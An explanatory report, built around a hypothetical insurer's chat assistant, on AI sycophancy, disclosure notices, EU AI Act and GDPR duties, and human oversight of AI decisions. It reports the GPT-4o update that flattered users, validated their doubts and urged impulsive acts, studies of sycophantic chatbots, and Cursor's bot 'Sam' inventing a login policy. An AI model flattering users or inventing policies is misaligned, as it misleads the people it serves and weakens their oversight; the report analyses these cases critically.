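The update changed GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using. OpenAI trains such models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

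Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests it had to pass before release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the expert testers who talked to the model explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

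OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few testers felt uneasy. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use over the next two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

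The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

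OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings from the other changes. The ratings were therefore one likely cause among several. User feedback also helped end the episode, since it was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend.

In the A/B test, OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of data it had just used in training, and any organisation could repeat this weakness. A model that has learned to please people who rate answers will do well when such people rate it. The testers provided independent evidence, but OpenAI had no rule for weighing their unease against good test results. The insurer would have the same problem if employees could report concerns but nobody had to act on them.

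### Do people prefer to be flattered?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with people. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people described a real conflict of their own to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version and the rest to a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that they also rated its answers about 9% higher.

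The participants all lived in the United States, and the researchers measured their intentions rather than their actions. The conversations were about personal conflicts, in which people may want support more than they do from an insurer. Even so, the man with the rotten kitchen floor would probably have given a thumbs up to the assistant that told him not to worry. If the insurer had compared ratings with and without the instruction "Be more reassuring", the version with it might well have scored higher.

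Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for cases that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

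The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief.

Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that was not really theirs. The researchers could often identify these cases only because the users had expressed regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. Users seem to have marked conversations down only when they had realised that they were harmed.

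The study can't show that flattery or bad advice caused the high ratings. Only some users rate conversations, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. A language model also did the classifying. A separate test used 360 artificial prompts and a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing answers by its scores made this kind of problem neither much more nor much less common. A developer can therefore use human preferences in training without simply copying what users like.

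Mitchell and colleagues draw on both studies to argue that a satisfying conversation can weaken the scepticism people need to oversee an AI system. If they are right, the most satisfied users may also be the least likely to report an error.

### What a rating can measure

A rating measures how an answer seemed at the time to one person who chose to rate it. Ratings are therefore useful for assessing qualities the user can judge, such as clarity, politeness and relevance. A sudden rise in thumbs-down ratings after an update is also a good reason to investigate.

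Ratings can't show whether an answer was correct unless the user already knows or can check. Ratings also miss harm that appears later or affects someone else. A later survey would solve only part of this problem. The daughter would still have given the answer a thumbs up three months after the pipe burst, because she still believed it.

The insurer can test how well its ratings track accuracy. Suppose reviewers check 300 answers with a thumbs up against the current policy and find six serious errors. That is 2%, the same rate as among all answers, so a thumbs up would be no evidence that an answer was right. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%, but even at the low end, some answers that customers liked would contain serious errors. The insurer could then use ratings to choose between two wordings of an answer, but only after somebody who knows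 the policy had confirmed that both were correct.

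## How do organisations tell people what the AI does, and does it help?

Customers can only question an answer if they know where it came from and what might be wrong with it. An organisation that wants to help them has four things to explain:

- that an AI is involved
- what part the AI plays and what a person still does
- what the AI is bad at
- why it reached a particular result, and how to contest it.

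"You are chatting with an AI" covers only the first of these, and the daughter could have known it and still believed the answer.

### Two notices for the insurer

A weak notice at the top of the chat window might read:

> Hi, I'm Sophie, your digital assistant! We use the latest AI technology, and our experts review its answers. Please note that AI can make mistakes.

A better one would be plainer:

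> You are writing to an AI system, not a person. It can explain your policy but cannot decide a claim. Our staff read about one in ten answers before we send them, so they probably won't have read yours.

The insurer would then add a second notice beside every answer that something is not covered:

> This is not a decision. The AI sometimes gets limits and exclusions wrong, especially after we change our terms. Please compare its answer with the paragraph from your current policy below, or call us and we will check it. You or the policyholder can make a claim whatever this answer says.

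"Sophie" sounds like an employee, and a "digital assistant" could be a person who works online. The sentence about the latest technology describes the company, so a customer may not connect it with her conversation. It also praises the system just before the warning.

The better notice states that the AI cannot decide a claim. The daughter took the AI's answer as a refusal, and reading that statement would have given her a reason not to.

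The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer and gives the customer nothing to act on. The insurer knows from its reviews that the AI's answers are weaker on limits and exclusions, so it can name these in the warning and show the current policy paragraph next to the answer. The warning appears there too, because a customer may have forgotten a notice at the top of the window by the time they read the answer.

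The last sentence is for the father. He never saw the chat, but his daughter might have passed on the advice that he could claim anyway.

The better version has disadvantages. More people will telephone, and some will wonder why the insurer uses a system that gets limits wrong. Someone also has to be responsible for keeping the list of weak points up to date. Customers who are warned about limits and exclusions may trust the assistant too much on everything else.

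### When "reviewed by a human" misleads

The claim that experts review the answers is partly true. In the insurer's month, employees read 1,000 of the 10,000 answers before they go out, and a sample of 450 of the others afterwards. But a customer will probably take the claim to mean that somebody read her answer before it went out, which is true of only one answer in ten.

The insurer could put "Checked by an employee" only on the answers that an employee did check. This would be accurate but could give the wrong impression, because the screen picks out the riskiest answers and reviewers miss some of the errors in them. Serious errors are left in 28 of the 1,000 checked answers (2.8%) and 60 of the 9,000 unchecked answers (0.7%), so the labelled answers would be about four times as likely to have one. Checking made them much safer, since 14% had an error before, but customers will compare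 them with the unlabelled answers.

Organisations are safer if they describe what the person did, for instance "An employee has compared this answer with your current policy", and write this only if the employee opened the policy. The same applies to promises about who makes decisions, since the remaining claims against UnitedHealth over nH Predict depend on such a promise.

### What EU law requires

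Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out who must tell people about AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission explained how it interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Situation | Who has the duty | What they must do |
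|---|---|---|
| A person deals directly with an AI system | Provider | Design the system so that the person learns this by the start of the first interaction |
| A system generates or alters text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output so that software can recognise it |
| A system reads people's emotions or sorts them by biometric features | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it |
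| An organisation uses AI to make a deepfake, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Label it |

The software company therefore has the duty to build a notice into the insurer's assistant. The insurer would have that duty if it had developed the assistant itself. The insurer could also become the provider of a new system by retraining the software company's model on its own data and launching the result under its own name.

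The provider may choose the form of the notice, but the European Commission lists several forms that are not enough on their own. These include a paragraph in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", a general statement that "Services on this website use AI", and a purely technical remark that the system uses a language model. Sophie's greeting nearly fails for several of these reasons.

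One prominent notice before the conversation starts is usually enough. In riskier contexts, such as insurance and complaint handling, the Commission expects that periodic reminders will probably be necessary. The system must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks.

No notice is needed where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. An average member of the audience must have almost no doubt that AI is being used, and knowing that chatbots exist isn't enough. A company's internal assistant for trained staff can qualify, so the insurer's call-centre employees may not need a notice, but its customers do.

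The duty also does not apply when an employee uses AI to help write to a customer, provided that she properly reviews the text and sends it as the customer's main contact. It is not enough that a person could step in. So the same answer about an empty flat needs a notice if the assistant gives it in the chat window, but not if a call-centre employee checks it and emails it herself. An employee who sends two hundred drafts an hour without reading them would presumably not meet the condition.

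AI agents have to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. If the insurer's claims agent writes to a plumber to ask about an invoice, it should say that it is an AI working for the insurer.

For systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, providers have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks that software can read. This delay does not apply to the notice in a chat window. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

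Article 50 requires little more than telling people that an AI is involved. A provider can comply without explaining what the system is bad at or how to contest an answer. The notice is also meant for people who deal with the system directly, which the father did not do.

### When human review removes the label

Human review changes what a deployer has to disclose only for text on matters of public interest. The insurer's chat answers don't fall under this rule, because each goes only to the customer who asked. But if the insurer used AI to write a public web page about protecting homes in a flood, it would normally have to label the page, because the page informs the public about safety.

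An organisation can leave the label off text that has gone through human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission sets a fairly high standard for this review. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spelling correction, a quick approval, a check by a second AI or the existence of a review policy is not enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies. The public should also be able to easily find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

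At the insurer, an engineer who knows about flood damage could check each statement on the page and sign it off. If the marketing department then has an AI shorten the page for mobile phones, either the engineer needs to read the shorter version too or that version needs a label.

The European Commission also announced a voluntary code in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). It includes guidance on where to put labels, a free EU icon, and spoken disclaimers for audio, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). Signatories commit to having policies for human review before publication and to making sure that somebody holds editorial responsibility, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.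 An organisation that signs has a simpler way to show that it complies. One that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and may get more questions from the authorities. The code covers marks and labels on content, so it does not help with the notice in the insurer's chat window.

The standard for reviewing text is useful even where it doesn't apply. An insurer that wants to write "reviewed by a human" anywhere could check whether its review would meet this standard, which reading only a sample would not do.

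### Workers and people affected by decisions

The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people to tell those people. It also requires them to inform workers. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

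A home insurer's claims software may not be on the high-risk list, while the program that sorts its job applications is. It would be odd for the insurer to explain more to applicants than to customers whose claims it refuses. It can give both groups the same information without waiting for a law to require it.

A letter refusing a claim could read:

> We have refused your claim because the plumber's report describes a slow leak, and section 7 of your policy excludes gradual damage. An AI system read the report and suggested this result. Our employee Jonas Weber then read the report himself and made the decision. If the pipe burst suddenly, please ask the plumber to confirm this in writing and send us his letter. If you disagree, call the number below and a different employee will look at your claim.

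The letter gives the rule, the fact the decision depended on and what would change the result. The customer knows whether her pipe burst suddenly, so she can tell whether the insurer has made a mistake. A technical description of the model would not help her do this. Jonas should write or confirm the reason himself, because a model asked to explain a wrong suggestion may still produce a convincing reason for it.

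### Does telling people lower their trust?

Many companies worry that customers will trust them less if they say they use AI. The best-known evidence comes from 13 experiments published in 2025 by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who research trust at the University of Arizona. More than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, judged people or companies that had disclosed using AI for a task.

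Disclosing AI use lowered trust in every experiment described in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). For example, students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

Trust still fell when the researchers tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output. Participants who knew AI well and used it often reacted the same way, and a positive view of technology only slightly reduced the effect. Schilke and Reimann think people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work seems less legitimate when a machine has done some of it.

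Trust fell even further when somebody else revealed the use of AI, so the two researchers conclude that being upfront may be the better policy (University of Arizona, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less, research finds*, 2025). They do not know whether disclosure will damage trust less as AI becomes more common.

Whether secrecy preserves more trust than disclosure depends on how likely people are to find out. Suppose disclosure lowers customers' trust in the insurer by 18%, and exposure would lower it by 30%. Secrecy would then do less damage on average only if the chance of exposure were below 60% (18 ÷ 30). A freelance designer might expect to stay below that threshold, but the insurer has 10,000 conversations a month. If each conversation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading a customer to discover the AI and publish the story, the chance of exposure would be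 63% within one month and 86% within two.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* also reports lower trust after disclosure, in both a vignette experiment and a replication. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites research that found similar penalties in news but a mixed effect in advertising. It adds that all this evidence comes from American, Dutch and British participants, so a company elsewhere can't be sure its customers would react the same way.

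The amount of detail may matter as well. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe. Both disclosures led readers to check sources more often, especially the detailed one. With 40 participants, the study could have missed an effect of the one-line disclosure on trust. Still, the results suggest that a company can't judge a notice by trust alone, because the disclosure that lowered trust also led to the most checking.

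None of these experiments quite matches the insurer's situation. A professor who lets software grade essays is handing over work that students expect him to do himself. Customers may not expect much personal effort from a chat window on an insurance website, so the penalty there could be smaller.

### Cursor's support agent "Sam"

In April 2025, customers of Anysphere, which makes the popular AI programming tool Cursor, discovered for themselves that the company was using an unlabelled AI assistant. Some users had noticed that Cursor logged them out whenever they switched to another device, and at least one had written to customer support.

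"Sam" replied by email that being logged out was expected behaviour under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. Goldman (2025) recounts in *A customer support AI went rogue* how a user's posts on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum for programmers, spread the story. Users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, though nobody has published a figure. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised on Reddit for the bot's incorrect response and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

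Customers complained that Sam's answer was false and that a machine had given it under a person's name. A label would have dealt only with the second complaint, because the policy in the email would still have been made up. It might have made some readers more doubtful, but others would probably have believed the answer, since they would expect a support department to know the policy on logging in.

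The case fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that being found out using AI is worse than disclosing it, but can't confirm the finding because the false policy and the hidden bot came to light together. In the EU, a provider could no longer sell an unlabelled bot like Sam. The European Commission gives an email from an AI agent, with a label at the top, as an example of how to comply.

Cursor's users knew they had been logged out and could compare notes with other programmers within hours. The important difference in the daughter's case is that sixty customers with empty homes, each given a polite answer about a thirty-day limit, would have had no reason to look for one another.

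### Does "AI can make mistakes" change how people check?

A warning can fail at several points. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with false but plausible answers, and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A customer may doubt an answer but not check it, or check it and miss the error. Most studies measure only whether people relied on the answer in the end, so it is often unclear where a warning failed.

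They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to use but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its advice when making diagnoses. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, people who were warned about AI as a source became more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false statements from an AI influenced them as much as before.

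Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people who solved logic problems and estimated numbers. All three measures reduced overreliance on the AI in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

The measure d′, how well a reviewer can tell bad answers from good ones, helps to explain how a warning can do one without the other. Suppose the insurer shows volunteers a mix of right and wrong answers under three notices and counts how often they question each kind of answer. The figures are invented.

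| Notice | Wrong answers questioned | Right answers questioned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| "AI can make mistakes" | 40% | 18% | 0.66 |
| Names limits and exclusions, and shows the current terms | 55% | 12% | 1.30 |

With the general warning, people question more wrong answers than before, but they also question many more right ones and become slightly worse at telling the two apart. A useful notice has to improve that ability, which d′ measures, so the insurer needs to test the notice with right answers as well as wrong ones. It should use volunteers, since it can't deliberately give customers false answers.

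There is some evidence that it helps to tell people where an AI system tends to fail. When Cabrera and colleagues did this, it helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues consider such targeted information promising but say the evidence is still limited. They also found no study that compared riskier and safer topics in the same experiment, so nobody knows whether a warning about exclusions would work better than one about opening hours.

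People seem to prefer specific wording too. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents rated phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly, and most already knew this. They liked direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy" and reminders that they could report a bad answer. But these were opinions about wording, and a customer who likes the advice may still not follow it.

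*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compares three labels on a chatbot that agreed with its users too readily. None of the labels did much to reduce the influence of the chatbot's advice. A basic notice that the chatbot was an AI made no significant difference to how people saw it. Two labels that warned explicitly about flattery made people trust it slightly less, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Several of these differences were smaller than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to regard as meaningful.

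A disclaimer might even backfire if people take it as a sign that the company is careful. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence in areas such as finance and medicine. Its evidence is weak, though. The 52 respondents were mostly young and highly educated, they rated their own trust, and the study did not measure whether they had noticed the disclaimer.

### Explanations and sources

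If a warning does so little, the insurer could have the assistant explain each answer, but this may make matters worse. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar danger. People who judged an AI's answers with the help of an explanation written by a language model trusted the AI more and found fewer of its errors than people who had only the source document. With a more concise aid, people tended to rely on the AI too little. The researchers suspect that people rejected answers they could not fully verify from the aid.

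An explanation or a link would not have helped the daughter, because both would have relied on the outdated booklet. The better notice therefore shows a paragraph from the current policy and invites a claim. A claims employee with the correct policy terms would then have found the mistake, even if the daughter had believed every word.

### What disclosure costs

If the insurer uses a chatbot in the EU, it must make sure customers know that the chatbot is an AI. It can decide how much more to tell them, but each additional piece of information has a drawback.

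Suppose 2,000 of the month's answers say that something is not covered. The insurer puts the longer notice beside those answers, and it prompts 5% of the customers who see it to telephone. That makes 100 extra calls of eight minutes each, or just over 13 hours. If the calls uncover five serious errors, the insurer spends about two hours and forty minutes on calls for each one. Its reviewers spend 50 hours on the flagged answers and stop 112 errors, which is less than half an hour each. But the five errors that customers find are ones the screen and the reviewers missed. If the insurer put the same notice beside all 10,000 answers, it might get 500 extra calls and spend 67 hours on them, mostly with people who had asked about opening hours or how to change their address.

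The insurer could also lose business because of the notice. MediaCat UK reports on an analysis of eight studies in which disclosing AI in digital advertisements reduced the share of people who clicked on them by 2.23 percentage points. People took the advertisements for low-effort work and assumed that the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker where the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines. A policyholder is in a different position from someone scrolling past an advertisement, so the insurer would have to measure its own loss, for example by comparing renewal rates for each notice.

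A notice may be meant to reduce trust a little. One in fifty of this assistant's answers is seriously wrong before review, so a customer who trusts it completely trusts it too much. The notice works if losing some trust leads her to read the paragraph beside the answer, but if she accepts the answer anyway, the insurer has lost some of her trust for no benefit.

The hardest choice is whether to disclose the AI in letters that employees write with it and check themselves. EU law generally does not require the insurer to do so, and Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that customers would trust the insurer less if it did, even if the letter said that a person had reviewed the text. A sensible rule would be to disclose the AI when it could have affected the result, as in the refusal letter, but not when it only corrected the spelling. The insurer could publish that rule on its website so that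 customers who later learn how it writes its letters do not feel deceived.

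## Who must oversee the system by law, and who answers when oversight fails?

The insurer's refusal letter names Jonas Weber as the employee who made the decision. Whether the law requires a person to oversee an AI system in this way depends mainly on what the system is for. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Home insurance is not on the list. The rules therefore probably apply to the program that ranks the insurer's job applicants, but not to the chat assistant or the claims agent.

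### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, in this case the software company that sells the ranking program, to design the program so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate for the risk, these people must be able to do five things.

| The overseer must be able to | In the ranking program |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | The manual explains that rankings are less reliable for people with career breaks |
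| Stay aware of automation bias | The screen shows recruiters past cases in which the ranking was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note explains that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A recruiter can invite the applicant whom the program put last |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A recruiter can halt the ranking, and no rejections go out in the meantime |

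The provider can build oversight measures into the program or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Under Article 26, the insurer, as the deployer, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program, suspend it if it may be dangerous and keep its logs for at least six months. A recruiter who may overrule any ranking but has four hours to review 300 applications has authority without support, because she can spend only 48 seconds on each.

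The training duty is much lighter for systems that are not high-risk, and it became lighter still in July 2026. Article 4 used to require organisations to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The insurer could comply by giving a short course to the people who review the assistant's answers, even if the course did not make them better at finding errors.

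### The postponed dates

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July, postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, such as the ranking program
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts.

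The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. According to the European Parliament's research service, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. But the new dates are fixed, so a company can't count on more time if the other standards are late too.

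These duties may not apply to some systems until much later. The rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the insurer buys its ranking program in 2027 and the vendor never changes the design significantly, the program could still be ranking applicants in 2032 with no one required by the AI Act to oversee it.

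### Adding a human does not change the class

In May 2026, the European Commission said in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by having an employee make the final decision. The legal blog Data Protection Report quotes the draft's wording, that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The program's purpose stays the same even if a person confirms each ranking. The law requires oversight because a system is high-risk, so oversight can't also be a reason to treat the system as harmless.

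There are four narrow exceptions, for systems that

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work a person has already finished
- look for patterns in earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that only copies details from CVs into a form can qualify, though its provider must document the reasons and register it. A program that profiles people can never qualify, so the insurer's ranking program is excluded if it evaluates applicants' personal characteristics. Splitting the work between several small programs does not help a provider qualify, because the Commission treats them as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that this also applies to AI agents that work together.

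The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed in July, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not adopted a final version. Like the guidelines on transparency, they won't be binding even after the Commission adopts them.

### When a user becomes a provider

If the insurer's personnel department prompts a general-purpose language model to sort CVs instead of buying a ranking program, the insurer may become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not written any code. A company can also become the provider by putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

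A provider has far more duties than a deployer. It must manage the system's risks throughout development, write technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the requirements, and register it. A personnel department that only wanted to spend less time reading is unlikely to have planned for these duties.

If the vendor offers its model for almost any task and does not consistently exclude recruitment, the European Commission would regard the vendor's own system as high-risk. A sentence excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the model. But if the vendor clearly rules out recruitment in all its materials, an insurer that uses the model for recruitment anyway changes the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The insurer should therefore compare the vendor's terms with its advertising before anyone uploads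 a CV.

The amended Act also specifies what help, such as information and technical access, the original provider owes a company that takes over its role. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### When a human step is too thin to count

Even if the claims agent is not high-risk, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an insurance claim very probably has such an effect.

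The GDPR allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

Because of the word "solely", an organisation may be tempted to add an employee who approves whatever the software suggests. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

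The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to explain it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice did not set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

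The ruling could affect the insurer if it bought a fraud score from a vendor and its employees refused nearly every claim with a high score. The vendor might then be making automated decisions, even though one of the insurer's employees signed each refusal letter.

European data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that real human review requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court considered this review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualified those employees to do it.

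If Jonas confirms sixty refusals an hour, he can't have read the plumber's report for each one. The decision is his if he reads each report and is free to disagree, even if he agrees with the agent 97 times out of 100. The insurer therefore needs a record of what he read before he decided, not just of how often he agreed.

Article 22 probably does nothing for the father with the burst pipe. He never made a claim, so nobody decided one.

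### The voluntary route

Organisations outside the EU, or with systems that are not high-risk, can follow a voluntary framework instead. Two of the best known are the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023.

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. It asks organisations to define the roles of people and AI in each arrangement, to assess and document how oversight works, and to make sure operators are proficient. Someone must also have the responsibility and the means to override or switch off a system that does not perform as intended. For an insurer, assessing oversight properly would include testing its reviewers, but NIST doesn't say how many errors they should catch, and it doesn't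 certify anyone.

ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Its controls include clear responsibilities, a way to report concerns, and processes for using AI responsibly. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

An outside auditor can certify an organisation against the ISO standard, but not against NIST's framework. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not how many errors its reviewers catch, so an insurer whose reviewers missed two thirds of them could in principle still get one. The certificate would not prove compliance with the AI Act either, because only standards that the EU has formally recognised for that purpose create a presumption of compliance.

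NIST's framework is probably more useful for the insurer's assistant at first, because it is free and the insurer can start with the parts on oversight. A certificate makes more sense for the vendor, which has to convince many customers that it is well organised.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two basic problems. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that are faulty or that they should not use at all.

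Suppose a vendor offers the insurer software that judges applicants' honesty from a video. A board member doubts that this is possible. The vendor replies that a recruiter always makes the final decision, and this assurance persuades the board to approve the purchase. But the recruiter can't judge honesty from a video either, so she can't tell when the software's score is wrong.

She may also get the blame later. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

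In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had clearly failed at her job, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent.

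Something similar could happen with the State of Oregon's form, in which a reviewer accepts that a wrong output is "on me". The insurer's reviewers have three minutes for each answer and let 28 serious errors through in a month. If each had signed such a statement, the insurer could blame them for those errors even though it had set their workload.

The overseer may also be in a weak position to object. In the opinion piece *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the AI Act requires a competent person with authority but that nobody says exactly who this is. She claims that it is often a senior employee whom the company let go and then rehired as a contractor. She gives no figures, but a contractor whose assignment ends next month may well hesitate to stop a system that management likes.

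### What proof would take

These objections are strongest against oversight that nobody tests. Green himself wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit their reasons to public review. The organisation would have to prove beforehand that its reviewers can do the task, rather than leave them to explain a failure afterwards.

If the insurer wants to show that reviewers catch at least 70% of serious errors, it could start with its planted errors. One month's 40 planted errors are too few to show this, even if reviewers catch 80% of them. If they catch 96 of 120 over three months, the true rate is probably between 72% and 86%, so the insurer can claim 70% but not 80%.

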